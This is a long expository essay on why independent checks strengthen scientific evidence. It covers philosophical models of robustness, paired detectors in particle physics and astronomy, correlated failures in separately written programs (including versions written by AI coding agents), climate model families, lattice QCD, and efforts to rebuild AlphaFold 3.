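William Wimsatt, who made robustness a central idea in the philosophy of science in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), also wrote about how it can fail. One of his examples came from evolutionary biology, where several apparently independent mathematical models agreed that natural selection between whole groups of animals is usually weak. The biologist Michael Wade examined the models and found that they shared simplifying assumptions unfavourable to group selection, so their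 conclusion followed partly from those assumptions.

In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann put the argument in terms of probability. In their model, an instrument is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and answers at random. Surprisingly, two positive reports from one instrument can then support a hypothesis more strongly than one positive report from each of two separate instruments.

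Suppose that an instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable one gives a positive report 10 per cent of the time, whatever the truth. Two positive reports from separate instruments are about 12 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false:

[(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1)]² = 12.25.

Two positive reports from the same instrument are 26 times as likely:

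(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1²) / (0.8 × 0.1²) = 26.

An unreliable instrument would rarely give two positive reports by luck, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument works.

This result assumes that an unreliable instrument gives a random report each time. But a miscalibrated calorimeter makes the same error every year. If an unreliable instrument repeats its first report, the ratio for two reports from one instrument falls to 3.5, the same as for a single report, so separate instruments are clearly better. François Claveau made this correction in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), though he also found that when sources are only partly independent, a little more independence does not always strengthen the evidence. Claveau's assumption is usually more realistic for detectors. The Bovens and Hartmann model suits errors that vary from one run to the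 next, which a longer run can expose anyway.

Jacob Stegenga objects in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) that different methods often give answers that conflict or are hard to compare, and that appealing to robustness doesn't tell scientists what to do in those cases. The dispute over the W boson mass is such a case, since agreement among the other measurements doesn't by itself justify leaving out CDF's. Stegenga also points out that scientists have no clear rule for when two methods count as different. ATLAS and CMS use different calorimeters but the same simulation code, so whether their methods count as different depends on which error is in question.

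Robert Hudson goes further in *Seeing Things* (2014), arguing that when scientists appear to rely on agreement between methods, they are really persuaded by evidence that a particular method is reliable. His cases include the mesosome, a structure that biologists saw in bacteria with electron microscopes and later decided was an artefact of how they had prepared the cells. Hudson argues that they reached this conclusion by working out which preparations they could trust, and that counting the methods that showed a mesosome would not have helped. He allows that a second method is valuable when scientists choose it to settle a specific doubt about the first.

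CDF's jet peak supports Hudson up to a point, because DØ's null result did not reveal which errors had caused the peak. But a targeted test requires someone to suspect a particular error, while a second detector can also expose faults nobody has thought of, as long as it does not share them. Physicists cannot calculate the correlation between unidentified errors, so they have to judge it from how differently the two teams built their detectors and did their work.

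## What do scientists do when they can build only one instrument?

Scientists who cannot afford a second detector can still look for some of the errors it would expose. For example, they can analyse one set of data several times, or use data from an instrument built for another purpose. Which errors they find depends on what the substitute has in common with the original.

| Substitute | Errors it can expose | Errors it leaves hidden |
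|---|---|---|
| A second detector added years later | Chance excesses; faults in the first detector and its analysis, though only after the delay | Faults in the beam; errors in shared theory |
| Two detectors taking turns on one beam | Chance excesses; faults in either detector or its analysis | Faults in the beam; errors in shared theory |
| Two analyses by one team | Mistakes peculiar to one analysis | Faults in the detector, its calibration and its simulation |
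| Separate teams analysing the same data | Effects of one team's methods and choices | Faults in the data; expectations that all the teams hold |
| An instrument that measures something different | A wrong explanation of a real signal | Errors in the theory that links the two measurements |
| A copy of the instrument at a distant site | Local disturbances | Weaknesses in the design |

### A second detector that has to wait

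The Electron-Ion Collider (EIC), planned for Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, will collide electrons with protons and heavier nuclei to study how quarks and gluons form protons and nuclei. The machine has room for two detectors, but the project's budget covers only one, called ePIC.

Physicists wanted two detectors at the Electron-Ion Collider from the start. *Science Requirements and Detector Concepts for the Electron-Ion Collider* (2021) recommends detectors with different magnets and technologies, partly because physicists are usually convinced of a discovery only when two experiments with different systematic errors agree. An international panel that reviewed the proposed designs in 2022 also supported a second detector, but only "when resources are available" (quoted in *The Present and Future of QCD*, 2023).

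*A Second EIC Detector* (Kim, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives four reasons for building one. The two teams could check each other's results and use each other's data to reduce systematic errors. The second detector could also pursue different physics, and its different technology would be insurance if something in ePIC performed badly. *2nd detector WG report* (Nadel-Turonski, 2026) cites HERA as a precedent, where combining data from two detectors significantly reduced systematic errors. The EIC should deliver collisions at about 100 times HERA's rate, so systematic errors will matter more.

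However, pursuing different physics conflicts with checking results. Supporters want to add magnets that squeeze the beam to a second narrow focus about 45 metres beyond the collision point. Sensors there could be close enough to the beam to catch fragments of broken nuclei, which would help physicists exclude break-ups and study only the nuclei that survive intact. In simulations that Nadel-Turonski presents, detecting neutrons alone missed 5.7 per cent of the break-ups, while the full set of sensors missed about one in 180,000. ePIC is much less able to catch these fragments, so it might be unable to check a surprising result that depended on them, just as CDF could not check DØ's muon asymmetry.

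The main objection to a second detector is cost. Stephenson (2026) puts the cost of the whole EIC project at $1.7 billion to $2.8 billion. Partners outside the US Department of Energy are expected to contribute about $90 million to ePIC, or some 30 per cent, which implies that the detector costs around $300 million. In December 2025 the project's managers were still working to fit their plans within an affordable total. In *The case for a 2nd detector at IR8 at the EIC*, the users themselves concede that a second detector would need significant money from outside the department.

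*2nd Detector @ IP8* (2025) replies that construction is a one-time cost and that a second detector would add little to the cost of running the machine. It doesn't say who would pay for construction. Its argument about timing is stronger. DØ started seven years after CDF, and the two made comparable contributions. A late start also leaves time to develop better technology. But the second detector can't be used to check ePIC's first discoveries until it is running.

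A US advisory subcommittee assessed seven proposed nuclear physics projects in a report that Dodge (2024) sent to the Department of Energy. It rated the second detector's science "important", one grade below the EIC's, but gave it the lowest grade for readiness because its requirements were "not yet fully defined". In July 2026, Nadel-Turonski told users that the details were still open. His group plans a short publication in early 2027 and then a longer paper. Meanwhile, the department has approved a second round of early purchases for the collider. In November 2026, its advisory committee, SCAC, is due to consider a report on which facilities to prioritize over the next ten years, and Nadel-Turonski's group has submitted its case for a second detector.

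### Two detectors taking turns

The International Linear Collider (ILC) is a proposed machine that would fire electrons and positrons at each other along a straight line. No country has agreed to build it. In a ring, particles circulate and can collide at several points, but in a linear collider they have only one chance to collide. *ILD Machine-Detector Interface and Experimental Hall Issues* (2012) explains that a second collision point would therefore not increase the total number of collisions. It would also need its own expensive system for steering and focusing the beams.

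The designers instead put two detectors on movable platforms at one collision point. While one took data, the other would stand beside the beam line, and crews would swap them in about a day. Monthly swaps would take up about 3 per cent of the collider's running time.

The detectors would share the collisions, as they would at the EIC. If a single detector would detect a new particle at five sigma, each of two similar detectors with half the data would typically detect it at 5/√2, or about 3.5 sigma. Their combined data would still reach about five sigma, apart from the time lost in swapping. Each team would need longer to claim a discovery alone, but could separately test the other's result.

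Behnke, Damerell and colleagues (2007) argue in the *International Linear Collider Reference Design Report* that building two detectors for one collider is worth the expense. One team could repair its detector while the other took data, so a serious breakdown would not leave the collider idle. They also expected two projects to attract more physicists and more money. They estimated that each detector would cost $460 million to $560 million in 2007 prices.

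They argue that two groups of analysts sharing one detector, the cheaper alternative, are never fully independent, because their collaboration wants a common answer. Separate collaborations can publish conflicting answers. Physicists have long held this view. In the Young Physicists Panel's *Results of the Survey on the Future of HEP* (2001), which covered 1,508 physicists, very few were willing to rely on a single large detector, but most of them worked in large collaborations and so had a professional interest in there being more than one.

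Taking turns creates its own engineering problems. *The International Linear Collider* (2013) notes that each detector would have to be realigned after every move, so a careless realignment could introduce a new error. The arrangement also made the two designs more alike. *The design of the ILD forward region* (2017) reports that the teams had placed the last focusing magnet 4.4 metres from the collision point in one detector and 3.5 metres in the other. By 2015 they had agreed on 4.1 metres for both. This affects only a small part of each detector, but particles scattered back from that region could then disturb both in similar ways.

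### Belle II without a rival

Physicists at Belle II, a detector at an electron–positron collider in Japan, have to rely on the alternative that Behnke and colleagues considered inadequate. Belle II's predecessor, Belle, had a competitor in BaBar, which stopped taking data in 2008. Italy planned a competing collider called SuperB but cancelled it in 2012 because of the cost.

LHCb can check many, but not all, of Belle II's measurements. In 2023 the Belle II team reported evidence that a B meson sometimes decays into a kaon and two neutrinos. Because the neutrinos escape undetected, this decay is extremely hard to find in the crowded proton collisions at the LHC. Belle II can look for it because physicists know the total energy of each collision and can account for nearly everything else the collision produces.

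The team measured the decay in two ways. One analysis looked for the kaon and used the general pattern of the other particles to reject background. It found about 27 ± 7 decays per million B mesons. The other analysis first reconstructed the second B meson in each collision, which gave cleaner but much smaller samples. It found about 11 per million, with an uncertainty of roughly 11. The combined result was 23 ± 7 per million, about four times the theoretical prediction and 2.7 sigma above it.

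The two results are compatible, and few collisions appeared in both samples, so the second analysis was more than a repeat of the first. But the second result's uncertainty was so large that it is also compatible with the predicted rate. Both analyses also used the same detector and simulation. Old data from Belle and BaBar can provide a further check. BaBar's data are more independent, because Belle II reuses Belle's magnet and calorimeter crystals.

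### Four images of one black hole

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) links radio telescopes around the world into one instrument almost as wide as the Earth. In April 2017 its astronomers observed the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87 from Chile, Mexico, Arizona, Hawaii and Spain. Each pair of sites measures detail at one scale and in one direction at a time. Five sites make only ten pairs, so even after the Earth's rotation has changed their angles, the data have large gaps. Many different images fit the data, and astronomers must make assumptions to choose among them, for example that the image is smooth.

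Theory predicted a bright ring around a dark centre, so everyone knew what the picture should look like. To keep one group's choices from influencing another's, the collaboration divided its imaging experts into four teams and forbade the teams to discuss their results with one another. Two teams mainly used a traditional method that builds an image from points of light. The other two used newer methods that search for an image that fits the data and satisfies conditions such as smoothness. When the teams compared their pictures in July 2018, all four pictures showed a ring about 40 microarcseconds across, brighter in the south.

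This made it unlikely that one team's settings had created the ring, but it could not rule out an error in the data or the influence of an expectation that all four teams shared. The astronomers therefore tested three imaging programs on simulated data from objects of several shapes, including a disc with no hole and a pair of blobs. A program tuned to draw rings should have failed on the disc. The astronomers kept the settings that recovered the right shape each time and applied them to M87, and the ring appeared again.

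The collaboration published its data, and outside groups disagreed about what the data showed. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) found a bright core, knots and a jet instead of a ring. They argued that the ring was an artefact, because the network had few measurements at scales close to the ring's diameter. The EHT team rejected their analysis as flawed. Other outside groups, including Carilli and Thyagarajan (2022) and Arras and colleagues (2022), recovered a ring with their own methods. The test with the disc also counts against Miyoshi's explanation, since the programs did not produce a false ring from simulated data with the same gaps.

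Reanalyzing the same data again could not have filled those gaps. The EHT observed M87 again in 2018 with an additional telescope in Greenland, and in 2024 its astronomers reported a ring of the same size, with its brightest part shifted by about 30 degrees. The 2018 data were new and came from a better network, although most of the telescopes were the same.

### A real signal with the wrong explanation

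The team running the BICEP2 telescope at the South Pole detected a real signal but misidentified its source. It was looking for gravitational waves from the first instant of the universe. Such waves should have left a faint swirling pattern in the polarization of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light astronomers can observe. In March 2014 the team announced that it had found this pattern. The number r describes the strength of the waves and is zero if there are none. The team measured r at 0.20, with a significance of seven sigma if nothing else contributed to the signal.

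Dust in our galaxy produces a similar pattern. BICEP2 observed at only one frequency, 150 gigahertz (GHz), where the two patterns look alike. The team had chosen a part of the sky that seemed to have little dust and used several models to estimate how much was there. One model used a preliminary map that the team had copied from a conference slide by the scientists of Planck, a European satellite.

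The team had, in effect, a second telescope of the same kind. The Keck Array, a set of similar receivers at the same site, detected the same pattern at 150 GHz. This was good evidence that BICEP2 had no serious instrumental fault, but it could not reveal the mistake because both instruments were recording the same dust.

Planck could separate the two sources because it measured polarization at seven frequencies, up to 353 GHz. On the scale that astronomers use for the microwave background, the background looks equally strong at every frequency, while dust is roughly 25 times as strong at 353 GHz as at 150. If b is the contribution of the background at some point in the sky and d is that of dust at 150 GHz, the two maps show

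BICEP2 = b + d,

Planck = b + 25d.

Subtracting the first from the second gives 24d, and so the amount of dust. But Planck's map was too noisy to do this point by point, so the scientists measured how closely the patterns in the two maps matched across the whole region. Noise in one instrument is unrelated to noise in the other, so it tends to cancel in this comparison.

The teams published a joint analysis in early 2015. They found strong evidence of dust and no significant evidence of gravitational waves, with r below 0.12 at 95 per cent confidence. Neither team could have done this alone, because BICEP2 had no high-frequency data and Planck's map of the region near 150 GHz was about 20 times as noisy as the combined map from BICEP2 and Keck. The South Pole team later added receivers at other frequencies, and by 2021 it had lowered the limit on r to 0.036.

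The seven-sigma figure ruled out noise, but to test the explanation for the signal, the scientists needed an instrument that observed at a different frequency from BICEP2. They knew to change the frequency because critics had already suspected dust.

### Two copies of LIGO

LIGO's two detectors are almost identical, so comparing them is a poor way to find design faults. The main purpose of having two is to distinguish gravitational waves from local disturbances. Each detector compares the lengths of two 4-kilometre arms, which a passing wave changes by far less than the width of a proton. Ground vibrations, electronics and scattered light produce brief disturbances that can look like a wave.

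The sites are 3,000 kilometres apart, and gravitational waves travel at the speed of light, so a real wave must reach the second site within about 10 milliseconds of the first. Suppose each detector has one convincing false signal an hour, and analysts accept pairs up to 15 milliseconds apart. The chance that a false signal at one site matches one at the other is the 0.03-second window divided by the 3,600 seconds in an hour, or about one in 120,000. With some 8,800 false signals a year at each site, such a coincidence will happen about once in 14 years. Requiring the two signals to have the same shape makes it even rarer.

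The second site also lets analysts measure how often coincidences happen by chance. They shift one detector's record by a tenth of a second, too much for any real wave to line up, and count the matches that remain. Then they shift it by two tenths, and so on. When LIGO detected its first gravitational wave in September 2015, the analysts used 16 days of data, which allowed nearly 14 million shifts. Each shift was equivalent to another 16 days without real signals, for a total of about 600,000 years. None of the chance matches was as strong as the real one. After correcting for the search's three categories, the team put the false-alarm rate at less than one in 203,000 years.

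This method assumes that the noise at the two sites is unrelated. Creswell and colleagues (2017) questioned that assumption after finding what they took to be matching noise around the first detection. Nielsen and colleagues (2019) repeated the test and found no significant correlation. Large lightning strikes can cause magnetic disturbances at both sites, though, so LIGO's scientists monitor these disturbances with separate sensors.

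Analysts can sometimes identify a wave with one detector. In May 2023 only the Louisiana site could record a merger involving a neutron star, and the signal was strong and clean enough to publish. But with one site, analysts have no second record to shift, so they have to estimate the false-alarm rate less directly, and they can easily lose weaker signals among the disturbances. One detector also gives little idea of where a wave came from, which astronomers need to know to point telescopes at the source.

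In May 2025 the US administration proposed cutting LIGO's operating budget by about 40 per cent and running only one of its two sites. The proposal was part of a plan to cut the annual budget of the National Science Foundation, which funds LIGO, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. In January 2026 Congress gave the foundation $8.75 billion instead, which removed the main financial reason for closing a site.

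## Do separately written programs and simulations fail independently?

Two copies of a detector can at least break down at different times, but two copies of a program contain the same bugs and make the same mistake on the same input. Software engineers therefore had separate teams write the same program from scratch, and in the 1980s they began to measure how often the resulting programs fail together.

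### Putting programs to a vote

In N-version programming, N teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. The programs, called versions, all run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one in 1,000 inputs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

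According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, but the cost of writing several programs mostly confined it to safety-critical systems. Some of these systems compared the outputs of two programs instead of taking a vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed by too much. In Swedish railway signalling, a disagreement turned the lights red.

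Both examples come from *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), in which Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

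They then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A version failed if it crashed or got any of its 241 true-or-false outputs wrong.

The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Knight and Leveson used the versions' individual failure rates to calculate how often this should happen if the versions failed independently. Their test statistic implies about 126 such inputs, which is a tenth of the observed number and 100 standard deviations below it. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

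About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot about 180. Using two universities didn't prevent shared faults, which involved versions from both. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the same mistakes as others.

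Voting still helped. Knight and Leveson later put the average failure rate at about 40 in a million for a three-version system, compared with 700 in a million for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the three-version rate would have been about one in a million.

### What the critics said

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and his former students. They argued that the programmers had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that such a small program left little room for different solutions. Avizienis claimed that the teams would have removed most of the faults if they had used stricter methods. In UCLA's own experiment with six versions, only one pair of faults was identical among the 82 found before acceptance.

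Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't measure independence. They found no test of independence in UCLA's published results. They also noted that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms, which gave its teams less freedom to differ. Meanwhile, a NASA experiment with 20 versions from four universities had found that failures were not independent, and one of the critics had taken part in it.

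Knight and Leveson counted a failure of the voting system whenever most of the versions were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed. One of Avizienis's former students objected that only matching errors give a wrong result. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no majority output has failed too. That is true of a system that must keep working, but the objection has more force when people use programs to check each other. If two predictions disagree, a scientist who compares them can tell that at least one is wrong.

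### Why isolated teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions can fail together even when their authors work in complete isolation. It is enough that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a version written by a randomly chosen team fails on a particular input. Then, averaging over all inputs,

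chance that one version fails = average of θ,

chance that two versions both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If failures were independent, the chance that both fail would be just the first term, (average of θ)². The variance is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose half the inputs are easy, so that no version fails on them, and half are hard, so that each version fails on 20 per cent of them.

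| | Easy half | Hard half | All inputs | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Two versions both fail | 0% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| At least two of three fail | 0% | 10.4% | 5.2% | 2.8% |

On the hard half of the inputs, the versions do fail independently. But if one version fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that a second version fails on it rises from 10 to 20 per cent. The calculation is the same whatever makes the input hard, for example intricate geometry or a case that most programmers' training has taught them to overlook.

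Eckhardt and Lee also derived a condition for when several versions are better than one. Voting can increase failures on very hard inputs. If each version independently fails on 60 per cent of them, a majority of three fails on about 65 per cent.

### Making the teams use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the teams work in broadly the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, A and B, each with its own set of hard inputs. The chance that both versions fail is then

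(average of θ for A) × (average of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, so versions written with different methods can fail together less often than independent versions would. Suppose that versions written with method A fail on 20 per cent of one half of the inputs and never on the other half, while versions written with method B fail on 5 per cent of the first half and 15 per cent of the second. Each version fails on 10 per cent of all inputs, but one version from each method would fail together on only 0.5 per cent, half the rate for independent versions. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reaches the same conclusion for redundant systems in general. If designers force the components to differ, the system can in theory be more reliable than one whose components fail independently.

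This is the best argument for giving ATLAS and CMS different calorimeters. Photons that are hard to measure with crystals are not necessarily hard to measure with liquid argon. But designers can rarely be sure beforehand that two methods will have different weaknesses. Two of Knight and Leveson's students wrote programs with different overall algorithms, but both overlooked the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this and the other 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

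### Is voting still worth the cost?

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, reanalysed the Knight–Leveson data and concluded that several average versions are better than one good one, and cheaper in the long run where failures are expensive. On Knight and Leveson's figures, a three-version system failed about one-eighteenth as often as a single version. Independent failures would have given a far larger improvement, but a team writing a single version would still have to remove about 94 per cent of its failures to match the three-version system.

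Knight and Leveson objected that almost nobody had compared voting with spending the same money on better testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, agree that diverse software is more reliable "on average". But an airline can infer little from an average about the particular set of programs it has bought, and in some cases a buyer would have done as well with one version. For example, six of the 27 programs in the Knight–Leveson experiment never failed, although nobody could have identified them after only 200 tests.

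Testing cannot show how often two programs will fail together in the most critical systems. US aviation rules allow a critical system to fail no more than about once in a billion hours, or 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that programs fail independently at that level of reliability.

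### The experiment repeated with AI

Interest in the method has revived because AI systems can write additional versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs. They gave the original specification to 23 language models in five coding tools and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a version that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

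On a million inputs, 27 of these versions never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 such coincidences would be expected if failures were independent. That ratio is lower than the students' ratio of ten because one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for about three-quarters of the expected coincidences. The 17 versions in Rust alone had 419 coincidences, when five would be expected.

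Changing the language or the coding tool often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. Ron and colleagues compared the failures of 146 pairs of versions written in different languages, and 81 of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake involved finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large if the points form an obtuse triangle.

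Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three versions. Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which they call the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. However, the same bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Discarding it would have reduced the average to 173, so most of the gain came from outvoting that one program.

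Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered much more ground, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models and five programming languages. They kept only the programs that passed three basic tests. Then they compared the benefit of voting with the benefit that independent failures would have given:

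effectiveness = actual gain in reliability / gain expected under independence.

On average, a single program solved its problem completely 88 per cent of the time. Voting raised this to 90 per cent with three programs, an effectiveness of 0.43, and to 91 per cent with five, an effectiveness of 0.44.

| Programs in the vote | Effectiveness with three | Effectiveness with five |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
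| All from one language model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two language models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two programming languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Combining different models therefore made the most difference, while asking a model for an unconventional solution hardly helped. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But the most reliable pair was right 97 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-OSS alone. Adding a weaker model can introduce more mistakes than its independence prevents.

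Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. Even programs that failed on different inputs often had the same fault. In one problem, 34 programs showed 16 patterns of failure, but most of the programs had made the same mistake, relying on totals such as the size of a grid when the answer depended on its layout. Comparing the inputs on which programs fail can therefore make them look more diverse than they are.

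The study has two important limits. It left out the largest models, and failures were less correlated among the stronger models it included. Its calculation of independence also treats the tests within each category as equally hard, so some of the missing gain may come from the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described rather than from anything the models share. Separating these causes would require knowing how hard each test is for programs written by people or by very different models.

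A second version can also expose a fault in the specification. Hickey (2026), in *Jas*, describes building five versions of a drawing program with AI assistance. When he dragged the saturation of a green colour to zero and back, two versions returned red and two returned green. The specification had left open whether the program should remember the hue of a colour that had turned grey. Most such gaps became visible with the second version, and versions beyond the third added little. Hickey did not measure whether the versions failed independently. They all used the same specification, so an instruction that was clear but wrong would have caused the same error in all five.

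### Climate models and their ancestors

Climate models are so large that few groups write one from scratch. A model divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes, often about 100 kilometres across, and calculates how air, water and heat move between them. Most clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas. Dozens of groups submit models to international comparisons, and scientists often use the spread of the results to gauge the uncertainty, although many groups started from another group's code.

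Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) traced the ancestry of 167 climate models, focusing on the atmosphere, and found 12 main families. Models in the same family often predict similar warming. A plain average therefore gives the most weight to the family with the most members, even if it isn't the most accurate. When Kuma and colleagues weighted the models by ancestry, part of the difference in predicted warming between two generations of models disappeared.

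Pennell and Reichler (2011) compared 24 climate models with observations of the twentieth-century climate and calculated how similar the models' errors were. The effective number of independent models was only 7.5 to 9, depending on the method. Even weak correlations can reduce the number this much. If the errors of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.1, the 24 models would be equivalent to about seven independent ones. Some of the similarity came from models built at the same centre, but models from different centres also had similar errors.

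Many climate models share an error in the tropical Pacific. The heaviest rain there normally falls in a band north of the equator, but these models produce a second strong band south of it, and the error has persisted through several generations of models. A scientist who trusted the majority would wrongly conclude that the second band is real.

Models that share code may agree because both are right, since groups tend to copy components that work well. Pennell and Reichler could tell shared errors from shared successes because they had observations of the past climate. Nobody has observed the climate of 2100, so scientists do not know whether the models' errors in predicting it are more or less correlated than their errors for the twentieth century.

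### Lattice calculations of the muon's magnetism

Particle physicists have a better example of checking separate simulations against each other. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet, and physicists at Fermilab have measured its magnetic strength to look for unknown particles that would alter it slightly. To interpret the measurement, they need a precise prediction from the Standard Model. The largest uncertainty in that prediction comes from quarks and antiquarks that briefly appear around the muon.

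Physicists can calculate this contribution from measured rates of electron–positron collisions or from a lattice simulation, which replaces continuous space and time with a grid of points. There are several ways of putting quarks on the grid, called discretisations. Each gives a slightly wrong answer at any nonzero grid spacing, but the errors differ and should all vanish as the spacing shrinks to zero. Physicists therefore run the simulation at several spacings and extrapolate to zero. If different discretisations give the same extrapolated value, the extrapolations are less likely to be wrong.

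In 2021 the BMW collaboration published the first lattice result precise enough to compete with the collision data. BMW calculated a contribution of 707.5 ± 5.5, in units of 10⁻¹⁰, whereas the accepted value from collision data was 693.1 ± 4.0. Other lattice groups could not yet calculate the whole contribution so precisely, but they could check a part of it called the intermediate window. The window leaves out the shortest distances, where the grid distorts the result most, and the longest, where statistical noise is worst.

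| Source | Discretisation | Intermediate window (10⁻¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| BMW, 2021 | Staggered | 236.7 ± 1.4 |
| Mainz, 2022 | Wilson | 237.3 ± 1.5 |
| ETMC, 2022 | Twisted mass | 236.3 ± 1.3 |
| RBC/UKQCD, 2023 | Domain wall | 235.6 ± 0.8 |
| Electron–positron data | None | 229.4 ± 1.4 |

The four lattice results differ by at most 1.7, less than 1 per cent, although the groups used four different discretisations. The value from collision data is 3.8 sigma lower in RBC/UKQCD's comparison.

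RBC/UKQCD published a lower value, 231.9 ± 1.5, in 2018. It already knew BMW's answer when it repeated the calculation, so it had several groups of its members analyse the simulation separately and blind.

Lattice groups also share simulated data. Most of the computing time goes into generating configurations, which are random samples of how the quark and gluon fields might be arranged. Several groups may use one set to calculate the same quantity or different ones. If the set contains an unusual fluctuation, it affects all their results, just as it would for two teams analysing one detector's data.

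When the Flavour Lattice Averaging Group, which reviews lattice results for the whole field, averages two calculations that use the same configurations, it treats their statistical errors as completely correlated. Averaging two equally precise results therefore does not reduce the statistical uncertainty. The group also treats systematic errors as correlated where they have the same source.

Simulations that use different configurations and discretisations still share some sources of error. A simulation produces numbers without units, so physicists must work out the grid spacing in physical units, usually by matching a known quantity such as a particle's mass. An error of 1 per cent in the spacing changes the muon's full quark contribution by nearly 2 per cent. If two groups match the same quantity and use the same wrong value for it, both results will shift in the same direction.

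The disagreement with collision data therefore needed an explanation from outside the lattice groups. In 2023 the CMD-3 experiment in Novosibirsk reported a higher rate for the most important type of collision than earlier experiments had. Its data would bring the muon prediction close to the lattice value, but nobody has established why the experiments differ. In 2025 the international group that maintains the prediction replaced the collision data in its main result with an average of lattice calculations, 713.2 ± 6.1. With that value, the predicted magnetism agrees with the measured one to within 0.6 sigma. As with the W boson's mass, though, physicists can't use this agreement both to confirm the lattice value and to test the Standard Model.

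## How was AlphaFold 3 checked by rebuilding it, and do the rebuilt models share its errors?

AlphaFold 3 is an AI model that predicts how a protein and the molecules attached to it fit together. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced it in May 2024 without releasing the program, so other scientists had to rebuild it to examine the method fully. Several teams did, and some of their models come close to the original's accuracy. But these models follow the same published design and were trained mostly on the same data, so they can make the same mistakes.

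### What the model predicts

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein, and biochemists call a small molecule that attaches this way a ligand. To find where a ligand sits, they usually crystallize it with the protein and study how the crystal scatters X-rays, which can take months. AlphaFold 2, announced in 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 3 also predicts where ligands, DNA and RNA attach. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict a protein and its ligand together.

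These models learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 200,000 measured structures. For each new protein, the software also looks up the sequences of related proteins, because amino acids that change together during evolution are usually close together in the folded protein.

In the usual test, a prediction is correct if the ligand's atoms are typically less than 2 ångströms from their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a molecule are about 1.5 ångströms apart.

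### A paper without code

*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) described the method in pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps that a computer cannot run. Outsiders could use the model only through a website, which at first allowed ten predictions a day and accepted only ligands from a fixed list. Nobody outside Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs could therefore test the paper's claim that the model worked on new drug-like molecules.

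Within a week, ten scientists protested to *Nature*, which had published the paper. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed it for the journal and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. In their letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues warned that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. They also doubted that anyone could fully validate a rebuilt version without access to the original. More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the end of May, according to GEN, a biotechnology magazine.

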